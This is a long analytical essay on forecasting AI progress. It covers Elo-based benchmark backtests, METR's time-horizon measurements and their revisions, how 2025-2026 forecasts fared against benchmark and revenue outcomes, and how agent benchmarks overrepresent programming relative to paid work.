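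### The backtest

To choose among the six methods, Pimpale and colleagues backtested them by fitting each one to older data and checking its predictions against newer data they already had. They used 38 models from a public leaderboard and six question-answering benchmarks, which cover areas such as graduate-level science, competition mathematics and following instructions. They sorted the models by release date into four groups and used an expanding window, in which they fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and then to the first three to predict the fourth.

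Besides Elo, they tried PC-1, a capability metric that is the first principal component of the benchmark scores. It is the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. The errors below are root-mean-square errors for frontier models on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.095 means a typical miss of about 9.5 percentage points.

| Starting point | Straight to the score | Through Elo | Through PC-1 |
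|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.082 |
| Training compute | 0.119 | 0.197 | 0.105 |

Forecasting from date through PC-1 performed best. Pimpale and colleagues still chose Elo for the agent forecasts because almost every public frontier model had an Elo rating, and many lacked the benchmark scores needed for PC-1. They could not use the methods that start from compute because developers had stopped publishing the training compute of most frontier models.

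Forecasting scores via Elo instead of from the date alone reduced the typical error by three percentage points, but the backtest is too small to establish this modest gain firmly. The 38 models came out within about 18 months of each other, some test windows were only two months long, and only frontier models counted towards the error. Some of the data also looks wrong. The leaderboard gives Qwen2.5-72B 1% on the hardest mathematics questions, against 38% for its predecessor Qwen2-72B, probably because of a problem with answer formats or grading.

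A bigger problem is that none of the six benchmarks tests agents. Pimpale and colleagues call the two-step approach "validated" and then apply it to SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and RE-Bench, but the backtest validated it only for answering questions. The backtest also covered only models with openly available weights, with Elo ratings up to 1259. Half of the rated models in the agent data had higher ratings.

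The paper's own agent results give a reason to doubt that Elo ratings predict agent performance well. In the same simple scaffold, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified and GPT-4o solved 21%, although their Elo ratings were 1284 and 1285. OpenAI's o1-mini was rated higher, at 1306, but solved only 18%. Visitors to Chatbot Arena mostly judge single answers, so it isn't surprising that their votes miss some of what makes a model good at working through a codebase. These differences may average out across developers, so the frontier as a whole could still follow the fitted curve. But the backtest's error of 0.095 isn't a reliable estimate of the error in the agent forecasts.

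### What a public leaderboard adds

Because SWE-bench Verified is popular, Pimpale and colleagues had two sets of results for it. They used their own runs with a plain scaffold for a "low-elicitation" forecast, then added the best results from the public leaderboard for a "high-elicitation" forecast. For RE-Bench, they had only METR's eight scores, which ranged from 0.15 to 0.51. Their best guess was that agents would reach a score of 1, almost double the highest of those scores, around December 2026.

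The 95% interval around that date is almost eight years wide, and most of it falls after the best guess. The intervals for the other two benchmarks are lopsided too. Pimpale and colleagues take this to mean that delays are more uncertain than early arrivals. Much of this asymmetry is arithmetic, because a fall in the rate of progress moves the date more than an equal rise does. If agents are two years from a threshold at the estimated rate, a rate 50% higher brings the date forward by eight months, while a rate 50% lower pushes it back by two years. With only eight data points, very low rates are hard to rule out, so the interval stretches far into the future.

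The leaderboard results were less comparable because almost every entry used a different scaffold, and changing only the scaffold could nearly double Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score. The forecast for January 2026 was 87% with high elicitation and 54% with low elicitation, and the forecast dates for reaching 90% were March 2026 and January 2028 respectively. On Cybench, the January 2026 forecasts were much closer, at 66% and 55%, probably because few people had tried to build good scaffolds for it.

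The high-elicitation curve is also fitted as if all of the improvement came from Elo. If part of it came from people building better scaffolds for this one benchmark, the forecast holds only as long as they keep improving them at the same pace. The low-elicitation curve avoids that problem, but it predicts the performance of a scaffold that nobody would choose for real work. Neither forecast fully accounts for reasoning models such as o1, which do better with more computing power at inference. Pimpale and colleagues warned that this could make even the higher forecast too conservative.

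### METR's time horizon

METR built its own set of tasks, tested each model itself, and reported a length of time instead of a percentage score. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

For the first version, Kwa and colleagues combined 170 tasks from three collections meant to cover skills used in software engineering and research. HCAST supplied 97 software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours. One of the easier ones, fixing the input files for a molecular simulation, takes about nine minutes. RE-Bench supplied its seven eight-hour tasks. The researchers wrote the other 66, single-step tasks that take between 1 and 30 seconds, because models from before 2023 could do almost nothing longer. A program scores every task.

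METR then paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken by successful attempts. For 21 HCAST tasks that had no timed attempts, the researchers estimated the length.

Each agent attempts each task about eight times, and a task with a continuous score counts as a success if the agent reaches a threshold set at human performance. The researchers then fit this curve for each agent:

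$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

$t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the agent's time horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. Suppose an agent has a two-hour horizon and an 80% horizon five times shorter, a typical ratio for the models in the study. The curve gives it an 80% chance on a 24-minute task, 36% on a four-hour task and 23% on an eight-hour task.

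These are averages over tasks that vary a lot. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where METR publishes new estimates, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Pimpale and colleagues fit a sigmoid over model ability, while METR fits one over task difficulty. The first produces a score that cannot exceed the benchmark's ceiling. The second produces a time horizon, which can keep growing as long as METR can find longer tasks, so one trend line can cover both GPT-2, with a horizon of two seconds, and o3, with 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date and found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with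 a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

METR's approach drops popularity as a selection criterion. One team chooses the scaffold and checks the results for every model, so the estimates are more comparable than leaderboard entries. But METR needs at least one to two weeks per model and skips some models altogether. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without an estimate.

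The graph has become extremely popular, though its tasks have not. *Against the METR graph*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, quotes the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, calling the graph the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. Forecasters therefore depend heavily on one organisation, METR. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) collected 71 quantitative results about AI progress, 52 of which came from METR's current task set. The collection is only a sample, but those 52 results share tasks and scoring, so they are not independent evidence.

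### Messy tasks

Real work seldom comes with an automatic score. To find out how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether a task is novel, limits the agent's resources, or has an environment that changes while the agent works. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. However, their success rates rose at a similar pace on the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks, and the researchers found no sign of a plateau on the messier half.

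This is useful evidence that agents perform worse on messy tasks but improve on them just as quickly as on cleaner ones. But a program could score even the messiest task in the set, so the comparison leaves out work that can't be scored automatically, where the worry is strongest. Kwa and colleagues accept that progress could be meaningfully slower on the tasks that make up a software engineer's job.

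OpenAI has since published figures for its own research work that fit the same pattern. In October 2026, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March (*Research acceleration*, 2026). An agent with a 16-hour horizon and the curve from the example above would complete about 80% of three-hour tasks in METR's set, so performance on real research looks much lower. But the growth looks similar. Agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, a higher rate than they managed in March on tasks half as long. At a fixed success rate, the length of task they could handle therefore more than doubled in seven months. These are OpenAI's estimates of its own agents, and the mix of tasks may have changed between March and October.

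The human times are also specific to the people METR hired, who were new to each project. Kwa and colleagues tested models on METR's own code changes, which took contractors 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models' success rates matched what the contractors' times predicted. A task that counts as two hours on METR's scale might therefore take someone who knows the project between 7 and 24 minutes, and an employer who hears that an agent has a two-hour horizon could easily expect far too much of it.

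### How fast the horizon doubles

In January 2026, METR (2026) released a new version of the task set, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. It re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. The estimated doubling time depends on the task set and even more on the starting year:

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Time from a 2-hour to a 167-hour horizon at the new rate |
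|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.4 years |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 2.3 years |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 1.6 years |

(The new figure for 2019 still uses the old estimates for the three earliest models. The last column is simple arithmetic: 167 hours is a month of work, and getting there from two hours takes about 6.4 doublings.)

Changing the tasks made progress since 2023 look about 20% faster. The new tasks lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of updating the set without rigid selection criteria. Costa compared the seven models with both estimates and found that a doubling on the old scale corresponds to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, so forecasters can't join the two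 series by multiplying one by a constant.

The choice of benchmark can change the fitted trend. Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, using OpenAI's estimates of how long each fix would take. The time horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The researchers suspect the time estimates caused the difference, because they seem too short for the easiest fixes. That would understate the older models' horizons and overstate the growth rate.

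Timing people on every popular benchmark would be expensive. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes to infer human times from how well models do on each task, after calibrating the scale on tasks that people have already done. This only works if human time and difficulty for AI rise together. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that they rise together unevenly. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, he replaced METR's straight-line relationship with a flexible curve. Difficulty for AI barely changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

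Fithian's result bears on whether progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration in several metrics at about the time the first reasoning models appeared, but warned that progress may not have sped up on tasks that are harder to verify. The best models of early 2024 had horizons of only a few minutes, so METR's 89-day trend starts in the range where a longer horizon took little extra ability. As a rough check, we can use only models that were already past 30 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes on the new tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had one of 320 minutes, which works out to a doubling about every 113 days. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but a doubling time near four months looks like a safer assumption than one near three.

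Uncertainty about the human times affects the trend much less. If every task takes twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles but the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested several variations in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, and none changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. However, accounting for failed human attempts, which METR discards, raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. Failed attempts made up almost half of the human attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench in the original study.

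However, an error that grows with task length would change the trend. If METR's stronger professionals tended to get the harder tasks, the times for long tasks are too short, and horizons have grown faster than the graph shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this without further data from METR.

### The top of the scale

METR can find where an agent's success rate falls to 50% only if the agent fails enough tasks, and by early 2026 METR was running out of such tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the task set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models complete almost all of it.

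*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the four-month doubling time, growing from 5.3 to 66 hours would take more than a year. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March she thought this prediction was much too low, but she did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

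With so few long tasks, small changes can have large effects. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the earlier task set, points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered most for the leading models of the time, so one or two extra successes would have raised a model's horizon considerably. Most of these were computer-security and machine-learning tasks, which developers were already training their models to do. This is a problem even if developers don't care about METR's graph, and METR can't prevent it by keeping its task set unpopular.

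In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that the ceiling is partly an effect of the 50% threshold, since the same tasks leave plenty of room if METR requires 80% success, and even more at 95%. He is right about 80%, and a forecaster who cares about agents working without supervision should prefer that figure anyway. But if 80% horizons are about five times shorter than 50% horizons and double every four months, they will reach the ceiling only about nine months later. A 99% horizon would take longer to reach it, but METR says measuring one would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

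METR's rule of leaving out models with horizons above 16 hours keeps unreliable numbers out of a trend fit. But it will also tend to make the trend too flat, because it removes the strongest recent models while keeping weaker ones from the same months. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, follows this rule when it extends METR's trend to tasks that take a person a year.

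METR published an update on 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. METR also added tasks that depend on judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

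The longer tasks let METR measure more capable models, but they also change the task set again. Costa estimates that METR would need about 31 models with scores on both versions of the task set to detect a 10% difference in slope between them. For the previous change, seven models had scores on both versions.

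## Forecasts compared with results

Pimpale and colleagues made their main forecasts for January 2026. Shortly before they published their paper, 421 people answered similar questions about the end of 2025 for AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. Both sets cover the same three agent benchmarks at almost the same date. Epoch AI has since compared the survey's answers with the results.

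| Benchmark | Best score listed when the survey opened | Pimpale and colleagues, January 2026 | Survey median, end of 2025 | Outcome, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | – | 40% | 40.7% |

(OSWorld consists of simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a program can check.)

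The fitted curve and the survey median were both six or seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified. On Cybench, the curve was 16 points too low and the survey median 20. The curve's root-mean-square error on the two benchmarks is about 12 points, compared with 9.5 in the backtest on question-answering benchmarks. Two results can't establish much, but the method's error didn't grow drastically when the researchers applied it to agents.

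On RE-Bench, the survey and the curve forecast different things, so it is unfair to compare them directly, even though the survey came much closer to the result. The survey asked for the best score anyone would achieve. Pimpale and colleagues extrapolated from METR's runs, which involved little elicitation, and warned that their forecast of 0.73 might be too conservative for that reason. A fair test of that forecast would need a late-2025 model in the kind of scaffold METR used in 2024.

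### Who answered the survey, and how the questions resolved

AI Digest recruited respondents mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. 73% of respondents said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of these had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. The medians therefore reflect a group that follows AI closely and expects fast progress. Other groups might have done much worse.

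The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Midway through, OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a reported score of 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%. According to Epoch AI, the median FrontierMath forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high afterwards. The overall median of 40% was almost exactly right, and the survey's most accurate, but this is less impressive than it looks because it resulted from combining the two groups.

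Three of the five outcomes also don't quite match the questions. Binksmith and colleagues, who ran the survey, asked respondents to forecast the best score on the original seven RE-Bench tasks, but the 1.13 comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of them. Its score on all seven would have been below 1 if it had averaged less than about 0.68 on the other two. But Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have beaten Gemini if anyone had tested them.

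The Cybench question specified the original 40 tasks. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, writes on her blog Planned Obsolescence that Anthropic had reimplemented only 39 of them and that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32. Counting the missing task as a failure would lower the score from 82% to 80%.

Forecasts for OSWorld are harder to assess because its maintainers keep changing the benchmark. An update in July 2025 changed most of the tasks, and about a tenth of the tasks rely on live web data. The respondents were therefore forecasting scores on a somewhat different benchmark from the one agents were tested on in December. Epoch AI also raised the recorded outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis, which doubled the forecast error.

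### Why the forecasts missed

Respondents expected very high scores on SWE-bench Verified because reasoning models suited its tasks, developers were optimising for it, and scores on other benchmarks had climbed quickly once they reached the steep part of the S-curve. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right and finds the lower result slightly puzzling. It doubts that faulty tasks held scores down, partly because 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model in its own runs. But to score as high as respondents expected, a single agent would have had to solve about as many problems as all of those models combined.

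Some respondents probably also started from too high a score. OpenAI had reported 71.7% for o3, but Binksmith and colleagues did not count this result because it allowed five attempts per task. The best single-attempt score in December 2024 was 62%. Suppose a respondent started from 71.7% and predicted 88%. With the same improvement in log-odds from 62%, the prediction would have been about 83%, which is close to the actual result. This can't fully explain the error, though, because the fitted curve used leaderboard results and overshot by almost as much.

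Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that respondents wrote for Cybench and suggests two causes. Some respondents said the benchmark was hard but didn't extrapolate its past scores. Others expected laboratories to avoid reporting high scores, because a model that did well at hacking tasks would attract scrutiny.

The belief about reporting was wrong, at least in 2025, because the winning score came from Anthropic. But neither cause can explain why the forecast by Pimpale and colleagues was also far too low, because it did extrapolate past scores and took no account of what laboratories might want to hide. More likely, both forecasts started from scores that understated what agents could do, because so little effort had gone into eliciting their abilities.

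In their survey, Binksmith and colleagues told respondents that the best score was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected the score to rise from 35% to 62%. The same improvement in log-odds, starting from 45%, would reach 71%, so the outdated score could account for almost half of the miss. A busy public leaderboard would probably have prevented this error. Preventing such errors is a better argument for the popularity criterion than the one Pimpale and colleagues gave.

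### Dates for reaching a threshold

Gemini 3 Pro passed a score of 1 on RE-Bench about a year before Pimpale and colleagues' best guess of December 2026, if the five tasks it was tested on are a good guide to all seven. That is within their 95% interval, but the interval spans almost eight years, so a result inside it is only weak evidence that the forecast was accurate.

The high-elicitation forecast was a score of 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%. Entrepreneur Middle East's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026), a summary of a business report, gives a score of 96% in October 2026. If that is right, agents crossed 90% between January and October, and the forecast was at most about seven months too early. Agents may have crossed it in the first half of that period. According to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress,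 growing safety concerns* (2026), Stanford's annual review of AI reported that scores rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a single year, though this is hard to reconcile with 80.9% in December.

There is less evidence on Cybench. Pimpale and colleagues expected models to reach 90% around December 2026. *Звіт Стенфорда* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal, also summarises the Stanford review. It reports that models could solve cybersecurity problems with over 90% accuracy, but it doesn't name the benchmark. If the benchmark is Cybench, the forecast date was several months too late, which would fit the miss in January.

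### AI 2027

AI 2027 is a detailed scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research and soon become far more capable than people. Its creators predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they report an actual score of 74.5%, which means the score rose by less than a fifth of the predicted amount. It was still below 85% at the end of the year.

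Here too the starting point was probably too high. The 72% looks like o3's reported score, and Binksmith and colleagues put the best single-attempt score at 70% in May 2025. But that two-point difference accounts for only a small part of the forecast's error, which was more than ten points.

The AI Futures Project estimates that progress across all of its quantitative predictions ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The group averaged over categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The group graded its own work, but it published the individual results. OpenAI's annualised revenue was one of the few measures that exceeded the scenario's prediction, reaching about $20 billion rather than $18 billion.

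### Revenue

The AI Digest survey also asked for the combined annualised revenue (a month's revenue multiplied by 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. Binksmith and colleagues chose companies that sell little besides AI to get a fair test of the models' economic value. This question comes closest, of those in the survey, to the kind of quantity that makes people interested in benchmarks. The median forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion.

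Respondents may have misread the question as asking for the year's total revenue. Epoch AI checked the 33 written explanations and found nine that clearly referred to annualised revenue and two that clearly referred to the full year. The rest were too vague to tell. Cotra did misread it, and her forecast of $17 billion was very close to the actual total for 2025. But she then realised she had probably just multiplied the starting value she was given, in which case the misreading didn't affect her forecast.

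That starting value was a bigger problem. The survey gave $4.7 billion, which included an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but Epoch AI puts the correct total for December 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting value. The old figure can therefore explain around 40% of the gap. The rest arose because revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8 in a year, which very few people expected.

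Epoch AI concludes that respondents were mostly right about benchmarks and had mixed results on real-world effects. This is a fair summary of the raw numbers, but those numbers are on different scales. A percentage score can't double from 62%, while revenue has no maximum. The table below gives the share of the actual change that the median respondent predicted, starting from the values given in the survey. It measures change in log-odds for percentage scores, in logarithms for revenue, and in points for RE-Bench. The last column uses the 80% intervals that some respondents added to their forecasts.

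| Question | Share of the actual change predicted | 80% intervals that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 144% | 87% |
| FrontierMath | 99% | 77% |
| RE-Bench | 94% | 87% |
| OSWorld | 73% | 86% |
| Cybench | 52% | 70% |
| Combined revenue | 66% | 58% |

By the first measure, revenue was no harder to predict than Cybench. But respondents' intervals, which don't depend on a choice of scale, contained the outcome less often for revenue than for any benchmark. Across the five benchmarks, they contained it 81% of the time on average, almost exactly as often as they should have. So respondents were more overconfident about revenue than about any benchmark, but the difference is smaller than a forecast of half the true value suggests.

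They also erred in the other direction, overestimating the change in public opinion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, up from under 0.5%, but the result was about 0.6%. Assuming that AI will have larger effects than people think would not correct both errors.

### What one year of results can show

The survey had 421 respondents but only five benchmark outcomes and one revenue outcome. If models had improved unusually slowly in 2025, everyone's forecasts would have looked too high. Benchmark scores also tend to rise together, so they provide fewer than five independent tests. A report from the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), lists the lack of resolved forecasts as a general weakness of the field.

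The median respondent was close on most of the benchmark scores but got revenue badly wrong, so knowing next year's scores isn't enough to know next year's revenue. Benchmarks could still be informative about revenue. To find out, forecasters would need more than one year of results, so they could check whether revenue tends to beat expectations in the same years as scores do. Binksmith and colleagues found that answers to most of the survey's questions were positively correlated, so respondents who were optimistic on one tended to be optimistic on others. This is evidence of what respondents believed about the connection, but it doesn't show whether they were right.

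In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Eli Lifland, one of the survey's organisers, notes that the median respondent expected human-level machine intelligence in 2030 and was about right on benchmarks. He writes that, naively, this would indicate that the world is roughly on track for 2030. But Epoch AI found that respondents who expected human-level machine intelligence after 2030 did slightly better on the benchmark questions than those who expected it sooner, though the difference was not statistically significant. A year of scores on five benchmarks couldn't separate the two groups, much as forecasts of MATH and MMLU couldn't separate worried from unworried experts in the 2022 tournament. One reason is that people can expect rapid progress on benchmarks while doubting that it means much for work.

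### Later forecasts and the 2026 survey

Forecasts from later in 2025 make benchmarks look less predictable. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored the predictions he made, starting in August 2025, as a member of a panel of experts and forecasters. He expected the best score on FrontierMath to be 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel did. It was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. He expected 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, but a model had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

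AI Digest's respondents had seen less data than Todd when they predicted 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, but they were much closer to the result than he was. How predictable a benchmark seems depends a lot on who is forecasting. Todd says he missed partly because he was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he put many forecasts halfway between the old and new trends.

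Experienced forecasters made the same mistake. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) how long METR's 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). According to Todd, a model had passed three hours by April.

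Revenue also beat forecasts again. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and that the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. AI 2027 predicted that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. In 2025 revenue beat expectations while benchmark scores mostly matched them, and in 2026 both beat expectations. This is weak evidence that benchmarks and revenue are connected, and the forecasts come from different groups.

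AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated their survey for 2026, with questions on benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up people's work. The software engineering question was about SWE-bench Verified in 2025 and is now about METR's time horizon doubling time. A prediction market on Manifold copies it, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* Another Manifold market, *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, copies the survey's question about an index that combines many benchmarks. Neither measure has a fixed maximum, so both remain usable after scores on a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified get close to 100%.

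However, they are harder to resolve. If METR replaces its task set, the question uses the new one, provided it is a clear successor and equally difficult at each task length. Someone has to judge whether it is, and that judgement could decide the answer. METR's change of tasks in January 2026 shortened the doubling time since 2023 by more than a month, and most of the market's answer bands are half a month wide.

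The survey's questions run to the end of 2026, but Cotra has already begun to grade the forecasts she published that January. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits her prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal by the end of the year. Over the summer she decided that the prediction had clearly failed, then looked more closely and found the case more ambiguous, a problem that doesn't arise when the forecast is of a percentage score.

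Uplift is much closer to what forecasters want to know than any test score is, but it may be the hardest of these indicators to grade. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) cites a METR study that found AI made people 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, which METR thought was too low because of who agreed to take part. It also cites an internal survey at Anthropic in which the average estimate was 4 times. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project settled on 2 times for coding. If the present value could be anywhere in that range, it might be impossible to tell whether a forecast that uplift will double within a year has come true.

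## How benchmark tasks map onto paid work

Pimpale and colleagues wanted benchmarks of economically valuable skills, but they did not say how to measure that value. One way is to match benchmark tasks to occupations and see whether the tasks are concentrated where people work and earn money. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) does this for 43 agent benchmarks with 72,342 tasks.

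### Matching tasks to occupations

The researchers built two classifications from O\*NET, a US government database of what people do in each occupation. The domain classification starts with 23 job families, such as Management and Legal, and branches into occupations and individual tasks. The skill classification has 41 detailed categories, such as "Getting Information" and "Working with Computers".

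GPT-5 labelled the benchmark tasks, using each task's instructions to pick every category that applied. To save money, it was given only 10,288 of the tasks, usually about 300 from each large benchmark. WorkArena, with 16,833 tasks, therefore counts about as much as SWE-bench, with 2,294.

They then calculated each benchmark's coverage. If $P(T)$ is the set of categories in a classification $T$, and $\varphi(E)$ is the set that a benchmark's tasks $E$ match, coverage is

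$$c(E,T) = \frac{|\varphi(E)|}{|P(T)|}$$

SWE-bench covers 13.0% of the domain classification, while GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks that experts grade, covers 47.8%. All the domain figures are multiples of 1/23, so they seem to be shares of 23 job families, with SWE-bench covering three and GDPval 11. Together, the 43 benchmarks cover 13 of the 23 families and 35 of the 41 skills.

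A benchmark covers a job family if even one of its tasks matches that family, so coverage measures only breadth. GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, also covers 11 families, but it is not a test of 11 professions. Nine tasks from the Remote Labor Index, a collection of freelance projects, cover five families, while 300 tasks from SWE-bench cover three.

The researchers checked GPT-5's labels against the judgements of two people on 90 randomly chosen tasks, and found 90.9% agreement for domains and 89.3% for skills. The paper's appendix describes the check differently, with three graduate students, 20 tasks from each benchmark, and agreement of 92% and 93%. The students graded labels the model had already chosen, which probably produced more agreement than labelling the tasks from scratch would have. Some tasks are also ambiguous, such as "Build a music recommendation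 system", which could belong to media or to computing. Still, an error rate of about 10% is far too low to explain the differences between domains.

### Where the tasks and the jobs are

The table below compares the benchmark tasks with US jobs and wages. The job and wage shares for three of the families come from the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). The office figures and the count of computing examples come from Wang and colleagues' chart, as reported in the newsletter summary *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*.

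| Job family | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples | Share of US jobs | Share of US wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | – | 45% | 3.4% | 5.8% |
| Office and administrative support | – | 17% | 12% | 8% |
| Management | 88% | 1.4% | 7.2% | 14.9% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% | – | – |

Computing's share of benchmark tasks is almost eight times its share of wages, while management's share of tasks is about a tenth of its share of wages. Office work, like computing, is overrepresented. The largest shortfalls are in professional work that people do mostly at a computer.

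Two of the figures Wang and colleagues published are inconsistent with their chart. They put computing at 7.6% of US employment, but the chart shows 5.2 million workers, which is about 3.4% of the roughly 155 million US jobs. Dividing by about 68 million would give 7.6%, so perhaps they counted only digital work. The chart also shows 676 management examples, which is 3.5% of the 19,179 they count, not the published 1.4%. Neither error changes the conclusion, because the lower share of computing jobs makes the mismatch between benchmarks and work larger, and 3.5% is still less than a quarter of management's share of wages.

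The digital shares are also uncertain because a language model labelled each O\*NET task as either digital or physical, with no option for work that consists mainly of talking to people. Managers do a lot of such work, so the 88% digital share for management may overstate how much of it an agent could do from a computer.

The benchmarks concentrate on skills even more narrowly. Most examples involve getting information or working with computers, which Wang and colleagues say account for only 3.1% and 2.4% of employment. However, they divided each occupation's workers among 41 skills according to each skill's importance. An average skill therefore gets about 2.4%, so the low figures don't mean that few people need these two. The skills that no benchmark task covers are better evidence of a gap. One of them is guiding and motivating subordinates, according to The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks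 obsess over coding*.

*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) also found this gap. It matched 452 benchmarks to the same 41 activities and found none for 17 of them, all physical or managerial. The count depends heavily on the method, since Wang and colleagues used a tenth as many benchmarks but found only six activities without tasks. Some of the matches are also generous, such as counting several versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, towards "Assisting and Caring for Others".

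### Why programming dominates

Wang and colleagues think researchers favour domains where instructions are easy to write and results are easy to verify. If so, requiring verifiable answers makes it harder to select benchmarks for economic value, because most of the checkable tasks a forecaster finds will be programming tasks.

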